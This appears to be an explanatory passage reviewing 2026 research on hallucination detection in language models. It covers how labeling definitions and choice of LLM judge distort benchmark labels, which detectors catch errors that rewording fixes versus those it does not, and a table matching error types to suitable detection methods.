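*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) examined the labels used to test detectors. The researchers had three small models answer 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and a person labeled all 900 answers. An answer counted as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false detail. A second person labeled a third of the answers and agreed strongly with the first (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

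Language models then labeled the same answers under two definitions of hallucination, "unsupported" and "false", which correspond to unfaithful and false answers. The "unsupported" definition covers any claim the reference does not support, and the "false" definition matches the one the human annotators used. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer adds that Paris is on the Seine, the answer is a hallucination only under the "unsupported" definition.

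The table covers the 300 answers from Mistral, of which the first annotator marked 147 as free of hallucination and 153 as hallucinated:

| Source of labels | False alarms (of 147) | Missed hallucinations (of 153) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, "unsupported" | 144 | 0 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, "false" | 40 | 17 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "unsupported" | 28 | 18 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "false" | 24 | 20 | 0.71 |
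| Llama 3 8B, "unsupported" | 65 | 43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, "false" | 2 | 117 | 0.22 |
| Entailment model | 138 | 2 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 12 | 81 | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 applied the "unsupported" definition literally and flagged 297 of the 300 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instructions but seems not to have flagged additions that were true, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the definition. ROUGE-L missed many hallucinations here instead of raising false alarms, because Valjakka and colleagues tuned its threshold to fit the human labels and set it at about 0.03, far below the usual 0.3.

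The study did not rescore any detectors, but its counts show that such labels could make a perfect detector look barely better than chance. A detector that flagged exactly the 153 answers the annotator had marked would match only 52% of GPT-5.4's labels under the "unsupported" definition and 81% under the "false" one.

Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that the "unsupported" definition is still right when an answer should contain only what a passage supports. It causes problems when the reference is a single name or date and the aim is to measure truth. The human labels are also less certain for long answers. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and the two annotators agreed somewhat less on those.

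Some scores also depend on how common errors are. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. Detectors with thresholds tuned on subjects where errors were common had an F1 of 0.06 on the common-sense questions, while flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. A company that sets a threshold using difficult test questions could therefore get mostly false alarms on ordinary ones.

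### Which method suits which error

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues distinguished errors that some rewording corrects from errors that no rewording corrects, which gives another way to compare detectors. They tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which answered trivia and SimpleQA questions from memory.

At least one rewording or change of settings produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the models had got wrong. For 36%, the models never answered correctly or expressed uncertainty, and for the other 2% they never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about a third of the confident errors that these changes could fix, and about a third of those they couldn't. When these methods tried to correct the errors they had detected, they succeeded for 29.5%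 of the fixable errors and 3.9% of the others. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the errors that rewording or new settings couldn't fix.

When the variations included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confident errors that remained uncorrected fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed half of these errors, although the miss rate varied widely between methods. Kim and colleagues found that detectors gave their highest scores to questions in the "uncertain" category, and concluded that these methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty.

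The way questions were categorized weakens that conclusion. A question counted as "uncertain" if the model never answered it correctly and expressed uncertainty in at least one variation. But the detectors worked from the original question, to which the model may have given a confident wrong answer. Some of the flagged "uncertainty" was therefore probably confident error.

The two kinds of error also don't correspond to what repeated sampling can and can't detect. A model that gives a different wrong birthday every time is wrong under every rewording, but its semantic entropy is high because its answers vary. Another model might repeat the same wrong answer to the original question and get it right only when the question is reworded. Sampling the original wording would then give an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary at random, while Kim and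 colleagues use it for confident errors that no rewording corrects.

In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, methods that used internal vectors were the best of the uncertainty-based ones at detecting errors that no rewording corrected. Methods that used the model's wording were the worst at this, since a confident answer contains no hedge to find. Each group had only a few methods, and some methods belonged to more than one. Together with the other studies, this suggests the following choices:

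| Error | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail that changes between attempts | Repeated sampling | Needs several extra answers |
| Wrong answer that changes when the question is reworded | Sampling with reworded questions | The reworded questions must keep the same meaning |
| Same wrong answer under every wording | Check against a reliable outside source, or a probe | The source may lack the fact, and the probe may not transfer |
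| Claim that the supplied passage does not support | Claim checking | Approves errors in the passage |
| Answer to a question the passage can't answer | Prompt that allows abstention, or a probe | May cause needless refusals |
| False statement copied from the passage | Check against an independent source | The sources may share the error |
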